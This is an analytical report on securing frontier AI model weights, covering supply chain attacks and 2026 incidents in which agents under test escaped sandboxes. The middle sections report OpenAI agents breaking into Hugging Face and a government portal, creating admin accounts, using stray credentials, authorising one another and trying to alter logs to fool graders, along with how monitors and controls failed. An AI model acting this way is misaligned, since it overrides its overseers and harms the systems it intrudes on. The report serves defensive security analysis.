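InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes malicious code that ran as soon as someone installed a compromised package. It searched the computer for keys to remote servers and for credentials to Amazon's and Google's clouds, GitHub, Vault (a program that stores secrets), and Kubernetes (which manages large groups of machines). On the laptop of an engineer who runs training jobs, some of these could open checkpoint storage, and the attackers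 could then get in without the package or the laptop.

The malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The attackers took some credentials from these repositories and, according to the company, no other information or code. The repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company later replaced these certificates, though it found no sign that anyone had misused them.

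OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, which would include the weights. It did not specify what the stolen credentials gave access to, so outsiders can't tell whether they could have been used to reach weight storage. It cancelled the affected employees' sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories, which is the right response because a thief may use stolen credentials weeks later.

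OpenAI had already chosen a safeguard that would have worked. On 31 March, its system for preparing Mac apps had downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another widely used package. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the signing certificate that time. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to two settings. The system identified one component by a floating tag, a label that its publisher can move to new code at any time, and it set no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI then began introducing stricter controls, but six weeks later they had not reached the two employees' devices.

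Dependency pinning replaces such a label with the fingerprint of one exact version, so that new code isn't installed automatically. A minimum-age rule makes the computer ignore any version published in, say, the past three days. Outside researchers spotted the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes, so even a one-day wait would probably have kept the malware out. But TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

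Neither measure helps if the pinned version was already malicious. Never updating packages also leaves their old security flaws in place, so someone has to review new versions and let urgent fixes through early. Checking that a package comes from its real publisher would have helped little here, because the attackers published through TanStack's own release system.

The same attack reached Mistral and, through Mistral, its customers. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device and reported no impact on its "global infrastructure". But attackers published altered versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models, and one of these collected credentials for about three hours before it was removed. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, counted more than 160 compromised packages in the wider campaign.

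Mistral also confirmed that the attackers had compromised a system for managing code, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. This seems to conflict with the assurance about infrastructure, though both statements could be true if "infrastructure" means only the systems that run Mistral's services. The attackers claimed that the five gigabytes they took included code for training and delivering models. Such code could help someone run stolen weights, but no one has reported that the attackers accessed any weights.

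### Preventing a leak and tracing one

Some of the safeguards for shared copies and suppliers stop a leak, while others mainly help the developer find out what happened.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it helps trace or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Careless sharing by people who know and respect the terms | Grounds for a lawsuit or a demand to remove copies |
| Watermarked copies | Very little, apart from putting off someone who fears being identified | Whose copy got out |
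| Secure reading rooms | Bulk copying by visitors | Who was in the room, and when |
| Confidential computing | Reading of the weights by the people who run the machine | Which machines received the key |
| Dependency pinning | Automatic installation of newly altered packages | Which computers installed a bad version |

Besides letting the developer sue over a leak, a contract can require the recipient to name everyone with access, keep the files on specified servers and report a suspected leak within a day. The developer has to check that the recipient complies, because a customer's new employee may never have seen the contract. The contract binds only the people who signed it, so the developer can't enforce it against someone who downloads a leaked model from a message board. A copyright claim might fail too, because the law on whether copyright protects weights is unsettled.

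A watermark identifies the source of a leak only if each recipient gets a different one. Ten hidden bits can distinguish 1,024 copies. If every customer receives the same marked copy, the mark proves only that the model came from the developer. Mensch said that Mistral's leaked model was watermarked, but not whether the company used the watermark to identify the customer responsible. Even a unique mark identifies only the copy, so it can't show who leaked it or whether the recipient was careless, dishonest or the victim of a break-in. A missing watermark is inconclusive, because hidden codes like the one Brown and colleagues tested may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

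Volkov and colleagues propose letting auditors work freely with a model in a guarded reading room, which they enter without phones or storage devices. They accept that API access would prevent leaks of the weights, but argue that it is too restrictive for a good audit. An auditor who sees only answers has to guess which questions will expose a fault. Studying a model's internal workings is also nearly impossible without gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes inside the model. Typing out even Mistral's 35-gigabyte model at ten characters a second would take about 111 years, but a camera could copy the screen much faster, so auditors need to be searched at the door.

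A milder proposal is to give the auditor a locked-down laptop that connects to the developer's research systems but has no USB port or printer. The auditor can work from an office, and the developer can cut the connection if the activity looks suspicious. However, this setup has no search at the door, and nobody can stop an auditor at home from recording the screen with a phone.

Volkov and colleagues believe that such rooms could easily be cost-effective in cities and universities with many AI researchers, but they leave the calculation to later work. They also leave open whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by a fifth or by a factor of ten. If the reduction is close to tenfold, few auditors would use a room except for the most sensitive models, and a developer could get most of the benefit by offering gradients through a restricted interface.

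Mistral's customer was building a product and needed the model in its own office, so a room would not have suited it. Such customers can realistically use either an API or, once the hardware is good enough, a sealed machine that runs the model without revealing the weights.

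## What changes when AI agents work inside the developer's systems?

A developer can withhold model weights from customers, but AI agents already work inside its own network. They write code, run experiments and investigate faults, and they need credentials to do so. Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights themselves.

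OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

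### Neither a person nor an ordinary program

AI agents make unusual account activity harder for security teams to interpret. The teams are used to accounts held by people, who do varied work but slowly and rarely overnight. They are also used to automated accounts such as backup programs, which run all night but do the same thing every time, so one odd request stands out. An agent works as fast as a backup program, but its tasks vary as much as a person's. If it opens forty unfamiliar folders at 3 a.m., it may be investigating a fault as its user asked.

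People can't approve every step. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 agents, each agent asks for one approval an hour, and each request takes a minute to read. Each hour's requests would take about 33 hours to read. Most actions therefore have to go ahead without human review, and the developer has to decide beforehand what each agent may do.

Rare behaviour also becomes a regular event when agents run often enough. After one of its 2026 incidents, OpenAI searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A fault that occurs in one run in a hundred million would occur, on average, ten times in every billion.

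Agents make loose permissions more dangerous, as the search tool did in the Alfozan case. An employee may have permission to open a forgotten folder of checkpoints for years without knowing it exists. An agent working for that employee may find it in minutes, even if no one asked about checkpoints.

### Misuse, overreach and mistakes

An attacker or a malicious insider can direct an agent. Someone who steals an engineer's login may also get control of the engineer's agents. An outsider may not need the login if an agent follows hidden instructions in a web page or document it reads. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company's agents were not careful enough about whom they collaborated with.

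An agent can also exceed its authority without being told to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this separately from misuse by people and says the risk exists during internal development as well as after release. Training is part of the cause, because a model that earns a reward for getting the right answer by a forbidden route, which researchers call reward hacking, becomes more likely to take such routes again.

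The third danger is that an agent simply makes a mistake. An agent with permission to free up disk space might delete the only clean checkpoint, or put a copy of the weights in a folder everyone can read. Delaney and colleagues call such errors important but leave them out of their framework, which covers only goal-directed behaviour. A monitor that looks for theft or deception may not flag a deletion the agent had permission to make. Backups the agent can't change or delete, and an inventory that records every new copy, work better against these mistakes.

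All three can produce the same log entry, such as a record that an agent copied a checkpoint to an unusual place. The person on duty should stop the agent before working out why it happened.

An AI model has already overreached during ordinary internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work for long periods. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards.

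### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident, which OpenAI described in a technical report published in August 2026, began while the company was testing how well several models could attack software. One of the models had been built only for internal research. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet.

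That isolation failed because a shared service inside the sandbox had wider access than the agents did. Agents first reached the internet this way on 26 May. OpenAI repaired the service, but agents used it to reach the internet again from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, connected its own agents to the attack the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July.

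On 19 July the agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network and obtained tokens for the service that stores the company's cloud secrets. The cluster supported the virtual machines where agents carry out their actions, so it was less likely to hold weights than a cluster that trains or runs models. No one has reported that the agents copied any weights, but it is unclear whether the tokens could have been used to reach them. Of the publicly known incidents, this one seems to have come closest to weight storage, and it involved no outside attacker.

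The evidence is also weakest for the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to review the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The intrusion fell outside those dates, so the public has to rely on the company's account of it.

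As part of its response, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and its close relatives by 23 July, so that nobody could start the model again. It later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing their keys. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, a little-used one that a complete inventory would have included from the start.

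OpenAI then removed the shared service, put agents' code in more strongly isolated virtual machines and added a second layer of network controls. It also said it was further restricting access to model weights. Its automated monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not cover these tests before the incident. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

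OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitoring using the behaviour seen in this incident. The monitors should therefore recognise this attack, and the result is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one.

### The Medicare portal and the September training run

The agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicine, not taking a hacking test. On 18 June 2026, after the Medicare statistics portal blocked it from some information, it got in without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The Australian government disclosed the intrusion on 24 September.

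OpenAI seems to have relied on the agent to stay within its task, and on the websites to block access to anything it should not see. The agent ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". No model weights were involved, but an agent that gets around an access block on a government website might do the same with a restricted folder in the developer's own systems.

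The third OpenAI incident happened in September, after the summer's repairs. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a misprint, since OpenAI would otherwise have waited more than two weeks to react.

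OpenAI's pause became public around 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked it to a different set of incidents from the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. Both may have contributed to the pause. OpenAI barred internet access from its frontier training, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the move to an offline environment. Before restarting training, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for remaining weaknesses and fixed the ones they found.

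| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | September training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | About 20 September |
| Discovery by OpenAI | 19–20 July | 11 August | By about 20 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September | About 25 September |
| Safeguard that failed | Sandbox isolation | Apparently, the agent's own restraint and the portal's access controls | Network settings |
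| Main change | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A review of past runs, already under way, found it | Offline training |
| Weights | No reported theft; unclear whether reachable | Not involved | No reported involvement |

Other developers' tests failed too. Anthropic's and Meta's models got online during tests that outside companies had set up. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, but its brief mention is thin evidence. In each case the testers had apparently assumed that the model could not access real systems. None of these accounts suggests that an agent reached model weights.

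### Giving an agent access

Every agent should have its own identity, which the system creates when the task starts and cancels when it ends. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the service that failed, which causes the same problems as any shared service account. An agent's identity should also record the model, the task and the person who started it. If an agent starts helpers, each helper should get only part of the agent's access. No agent should be able to create accounts. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

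An agent's access should be narrower than its user's. Suppose a researcher who is allowed to copy checkpoints asks an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down. The agent needs access to that run's logs for perhaps two hours. If it inherits the researcher's permissions, it can also copy the checkpoints.

Limiting an agent's permissions does little if the agent can find other people's credentials. Condon reports that OpenAI's agents found developer keys for US Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. At Hugging Face, agents used credentials that their owners had accidentally left on the internet. An employee who finds a colleague's key will usually leave it alone or report it, but an agent that is stuck may try it. Developers should remove stray keys from everything an agent can read, including old code and chat.

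Each agent also needs a named human owner who receives its alerts, can stop it, and has to renew its access. Someone who owns 300 agents doesn't really supervise any of them, so the developer should limit how many each person owns. It should also prevent agents from authorising one another. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because an action seemed outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board, and the first treated that as permission.

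Logs should come from a separate system that the agent can't edit or switch off. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to fool an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, which suggests that keeping those logs separate worked. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research later found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

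The most valuable way to protect the weights is to give agents no standing route to them. This is practical because an agent never needs to open the weight files, any more than a person using ChatGPT does. The weights of the model behind the agent sit on a server, which sends instructions to a separate sandbox where the agent's code runs. To steal the weights, the agent would have to get from the sandbox to that server or to checkpoint storage, and the developer can leave out any network connection from the sandbox to either one.

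Agents that do AI research are harder to separate from the weights, because they have to start training runs. But they can submit a request to a separate program that loads the checkpoint, runs the job and returns the measurements. If a task requires copying a checkpoint, people can approve that one copy, and the system can block further copying afterwards.

Monitoring can't replace this separation. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. If the staff it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. In that hour, two full copies of a 2.1-terabyte weights file could leave over a fast connection, but at one megabyte per second only 3.6 gigabytes would get out, less than 0.2 per cent of the file. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of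 the work it covers.

### A privileged account or a new kind of insider?

Companies have long managed accounts with unusual power, such as those of database administrators, by granting access for short periods, recording each session and requiring approval for dangerous actions. On one view, agents need little more than the same treatment. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this view. It says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege and isolation matter as much as ever. A shared credential, an over-connected service and a wrong network setting would have worried a security engineer before agents existed.

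The other view is that an agent is a new kind of insider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, already includes models copying themselves out among the insider threats that developers should guard against. Unlike an ordinary service account, OpenAI's agents looked for another way in when a system refused them access, and they shared what they found with agents working on other tasks.

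However, the comparison with human insiders can mislead. A developer can't deter an agent with the threat of prison, and background checks don't apply. But the developer can run the same model through thousands of trial situations before giving it any access, which it could never do with an employee. OpenAI put models in simulated tests with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, while OpenAI's newer model Astra never did.

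That is a large improvement, but it comes from the company's own tests, which it had modelled on an incident it already understood. Even if a model made no attempts in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 agents in the same situation would make about 30 attempts.

Copies of one model also tend to share faults. A rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights relies on their having different loyalties and making different mistakes. Two agents running the same model may both follow the same false instruction, so the second approval adds little protection. At least one approver should therefore be a person.

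The account-management view is the better guide to which controls to build, because those controls work whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour. The insider view is more useful for deciding how strict to make them. A developer can expect most employees never to try to access systems they have no reason to use, but after 2026 it should assume that some of its agents will try to access all of them.

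## Why do known weaknesses persist and breaches go unnoticed?

About six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw that its agents were getting out of their sandbox. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled its security response in early July didn't know that the message board existed or how much it mattered.

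OpenAI had two more chances to act. On 27 June, according to its technical report, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and crashed a shared service, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, closed the routes they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Fortune reported that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

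A hacking test naturally sets off hacking alarms, which makes the decision on 27 June easier to understand, though OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasoning. But if the staff had known what the other team saw in May, they would have had good reason to think that the agents were no longer keeping to the test. Stopping the test might not have prevented the attack two weeks later, because the agents used a different flaw for it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

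The missed warning signs also matter for the weights, because the agents went on to reach OpenAI's cloud secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. It is not public whether any of these secrets gave access to weight storage. A developer should keep its monitoring credentials out of reach of the systems it monitors, since an intruder who has them may be able to interfere with the alerts.

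### Decisions that belong to nobody

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) helps explain how a company can lose a warning like the one in May. The researchers applied three systems-safety methods to a hypothetical frontier developer that lets AI agents write code. They reconstructed a generic developer from laws and public documents, such as developers' safety frameworks and risk reports.

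The study is about losing control of agents, meaning that people can no longer limit, check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. It isn't specifically about weight theft, but a developer relies on much the same permissions, alerts and on-call staff to protect its weights. These three methods of risk analysis look for ways in which working parts can combine to cause harm, while many older methods look for a part that breaks.

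The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), examines the plan for running a system. Analysts check whether each control has someone to operate it, and whether that person gets the information they need. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they don't name who carries out four important tasks:

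- keeping the access rules up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

They also name someone who can approve a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but no one who can cut its use back.

Developers may well have assigned these tasks privately, so the gaps are in what outsiders can check. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a misbehaving model, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that one of the gaps also existed to some extent inside the company.

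### When a working control acts too late

Analysts use the second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to map who gives commands to whom and work out how each command could lead to harm, for example if nobody gives it or it comes at the wrong time. Carlucci and colleagues highlight a case in which the safety team orders an agent shut down after it has done damage. Nothing in the system has broken, but the alert may have sat in a queue, or the team may have had to wait too long for an approval.

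With weights, it is possible to calculate when a response comes too late. The response has to finish before the copying does:

detection + triage + authority + shutdown < size of the copy ÷ transfer speed

Suppose a thief starts copying a 2.1-terabyte model at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy will take 4 hours and 40 minutes. An alarm goes off after half an hour. The on-call engineer opens the alert 40 minutes later and spends another 50 minutes ruling out a scheduled backup. A training run uses the same connection, so the engineer can't cut it without permission from a director, who is asleep. The delays in this example are invented.

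| Time | What has happened | Delay added | Full copy taken | Quarter-size copy taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Copying starts | None | 0% | 0% |
| 02:30 | Detection: the alarm goes off | 30 minutes | 11% | 43% |
| 04:00 | Triage: the engineer rules out a backup | 90 minutes | 43% | All |
| 06:00 | Authority: the director gives permission | 2 hours | 86% | All |
| 06:45 | Shutdown: the engineer closes the connection | 45 minutes | All | All |

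The thief has the full file at 06:40, five minutes before the connection closes, even though the alarm worked, the engineer judged it correctly, and the director made the right decision.

The longest delay is the wait for permission. If the engineer could cut the connection alone, the transfer would stop at 04:45, with 59 per cent of the file stolen. That would be a serious loss, but a model missing two-fifths of its weights won't run properly. Letting the engineer act alone wouldn't stop a thief who took a compressed copy a quarter of the size, because that transfer would finish at 03:10, just as the engineer opens the alert.

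To stop the smaller copy, the developer has to shorten every step. An engineer who answered at once and kept to OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for judging severe alerts would decide by 03:00, leaving ten minutes to close the connection. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests quickly and to end them automatically if no engineer answers the page.

A developer could also have the system hold any large transfer of weights as soon as the alarm goes off. The hold would sometimes delay a legitimate backup by a few hours, but that is worth accepting because nobody can undo a theft. With an egress limit of one megabyte per second, only 17 gigabytes would get out even with the slow response in the table.

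### How safeguards wear away

With the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look for ways that small, normal variations in how people and systems work could add up to an accident even though nothing fails. Carlucci and colleagues describe four, and the most important for weights is one they call correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, managers grant exceptions to permissions, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while agents produce more and more code for people to review. Each of these decisions is reasonable, but the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and annoyance at false alarms, drive all of them, so several safeguards weaken at once.

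Protection can weaken sharply when several safeguards slip together. Suppose an intruder has to get past four independent safeguards, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks. All four will miss about one attack in 10,000. If the miss rate of each safeguard triples to 30 per cent, the share of attacks that get past all four rises 81-fold, to 81 in 10,000.

Temporary exceptions are a common way for known weaknesses to persist. If a company grants ten a month and its staff close nine of them on time, 24 will still be open after two years, and the people who asked for them may have changed jobs. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the number and age of exceptions, as well as the time between an alert and the response. A developer that tracked both could see its protection weakening before anyone exploited it.

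The other three patterns concern AI agents more directly. A company may upgrade a model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. Code written by agents can gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge new code. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code.

False alarms wear people down too. If a team receives 200 alerts a week and only one a year is a real attack, someone who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with training tasks. By spring 2026, the company's automated checks were flagging faulty tasks, including some that models could cheat on, faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more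 than 10 per cent of those in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. These flags concerned training quality, but a security team with too many alerts will face the same temptation. Having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts would show how often real ones are dismissed.

Carlucci and colleagues can't say whether the drift they describe is happening at any real developer, or how quickly, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work and they had only public descriptions of how the work should be done. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, as a thief would. They dropped one pattern, in which an agent's ordinary work would let data leak out, because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed, including egress limits. That pattern may still be realistic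 at a developer without those safeguards.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Security weaknesses can persist even after staff report them to leadership. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that they took those concerns to top executives and the board, The Indian Express reports. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology with relative ease. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

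*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) summarises a New York Times account, based on anonymous sources, of how OpenAI executives responded when a hacker broke into the company's internal discussions in 2023. The executives told staff in April and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the police, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. According to the sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

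Later that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". There is no public evidence that China learned anything from this break-in. But Aschenbrenner was warning about weak protection, and such a warning can be right even if nobody has exploited the weakness yet. He later said that OpenAI had fired him after he raised his concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security.

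A more recent warning proved largely correct. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack.

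Outsiders also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, told the Times that his team's report of a flaw in September 2026 made no progress until he contacted friends at OpenAI. The flaw exposed users' chat logs on a device that an attacker had already compromised, and did not involve weights. OpenAI fixed it and paid $500. When Hacktron's researchers reported their break-in, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, but people who expect such a reply may not report the flaws they find.

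This evidence has weaknesses. Most of the employees are anonymous, people who feel ignored are more likely to talk to reporters, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Almost any large company also has engineers who think it spends too little on security. But the account is still convincing on the main points, because OpenAI's own reports confirm gaps in its monitoring and in how staff passed on warnings.

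### How the companies responded

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She described its recent actions as a programme working as intended, "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI had taken some steps before 2026. Stuckey joined in October 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff.

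In the largest reported change, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026. Only one person described this to Reuters, and the number of engineers is not public. In early November, after Reuters had asked for comment on the staff warnings, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint". According to the announcement, as reproduced by Mediafax, OpenAI would work with Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had got into Anthropic's business systems. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for critical flaws and offered up to $172,000 for exceptional ones.

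These steps are substantial, but several followed an embarrassment. The tightening in 2025 sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that allegedly relied on ChatGPT's answers. The reassignment in August came weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The drift can also start again when the sprint ends and the engineers return to their old jobs.

Anthropic began a similar effort before its own incidents came to light. In early April 2026 its security team took charge of a company-wide push to strengthen defences, and Anthropic disclosed this push on 31 August. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers joined them, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This is a better design than a sprint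 with a fixed end date, which lets teams leave when the time is up even if they haven't met the criteria.

As part of the push, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain the weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But the company admits that the work left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and its models got online in those evaluations.

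Security projects also compete with one another for staff. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. In it, Anthropic moved the first phase of a project on extremely secure research environments from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that the same people could work on more general hardening. In October it reported that it had broadly completed the phase but had put little effort into the matching physical security because of other work. The target date for the general hardening is July 2027. Because Anthropic publishes these dates, outsiders can see when security work slips and ask why.

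### Is it rational to put speed first?

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. The claim is plausible because a developer that delays a model to improve its security bears the whole loss from the delay, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

Suppose a security programme would cost a developer $1 billion in delays and cut the chance of its weights being stolen that year from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, the programme would save it $400 million on average, so a profit-seeking company would skip it. But if the theft would also cost the rest of the world $100 billion, for example through cyberattacks, the programme would save $4.4 billion overall. Skipping it would leave the developer's shareholders $600 million better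 off on average and everyone else $4 billion worse off.

These numbers are invented, and the developer's own loss is especially hard to estimate. It would still have its model after a theft, and the model would be out of date within a year or two. A criminal group that sold the weights openly could badly damage the business. A foreign state that used them quietly might cost the developer very little, or little that it would notice. Developers therefore have the least incentive to prevent the thefts that worry governments most.

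OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that putting speed first can slow a company down. The company says that its response to the Hugging Face attack brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and OpenAI later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Executives probably saved little time by comparison when they didn't add monitoring to the tests. But the attack was conspicuous and its victim went public, so it caused OpenAI far more trouble than a quiet theft might have.

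Competition also adds to the cost of delay, much of which comes from rivals who don't delay. If every developer had to carry out the same programme, it might cost each $300 million instead of $1 billion, which would make it worthwhile even for a company that cared only about its own losses. Anthropic made a related argument in August when it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Leading companies may also like such a mechanism because it would hold back the rivals behind them, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

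Competition is a poor explanation for what happened in May and June, though it can explain why executives refused to slow down testing. The team that saw agents on the internet could have told the people responsible for security without delaying any release. A rule that made every such sighting an incident with a named person in charge would not have delayed a release either. Letting the on-call engineer cut off a suspicious transfer at four in the morning, without waking a director for approval, would also require little sacrifice.

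## How well do operational risk taxonomies describe these failures?

After an incident, a developer has to record what went wrong in a way that allows comparison with other incidents. If one team files a leak under "human error" and another files a similar leak under "configuration", nobody may notice that the same thing has happened twice. Operational risk taxonomies provide common labels, but the best-known ones predate frontier AI and were designed mainly for banks and ordinary office systems.

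### What Basel II counts as a loss

The most widely used definition of operational risk comes from banking regulation. In 2004, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published Basel II, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Its chapter *V. Operational Risk* defines the term as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A later standard, *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*, replaced the rules around this definition but kept the definition.

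The definition gives four causes. Banks also sort their losses by what happened, using the seven event types listed in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a chapter of the current rules. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Event type | What it covers | What an AI developer might file there |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Theft, fraud or deliberate rule-breaking that involves an insider | An engineer copies a checkpoint to sell it |
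| External fraud | Theft, fraud or law-breaking by outsiders, including hacking | An intruder copies a checkpoint |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law, injury claims, discrimination | An employee sues over an unfair leak investigation |
| Clients, products and business practices | Negligent failure to meet a duty to clients, or a badly designed product | The developer exposes a model it trained for a customer |
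| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism | A fire destroys the only clean checkpoint |
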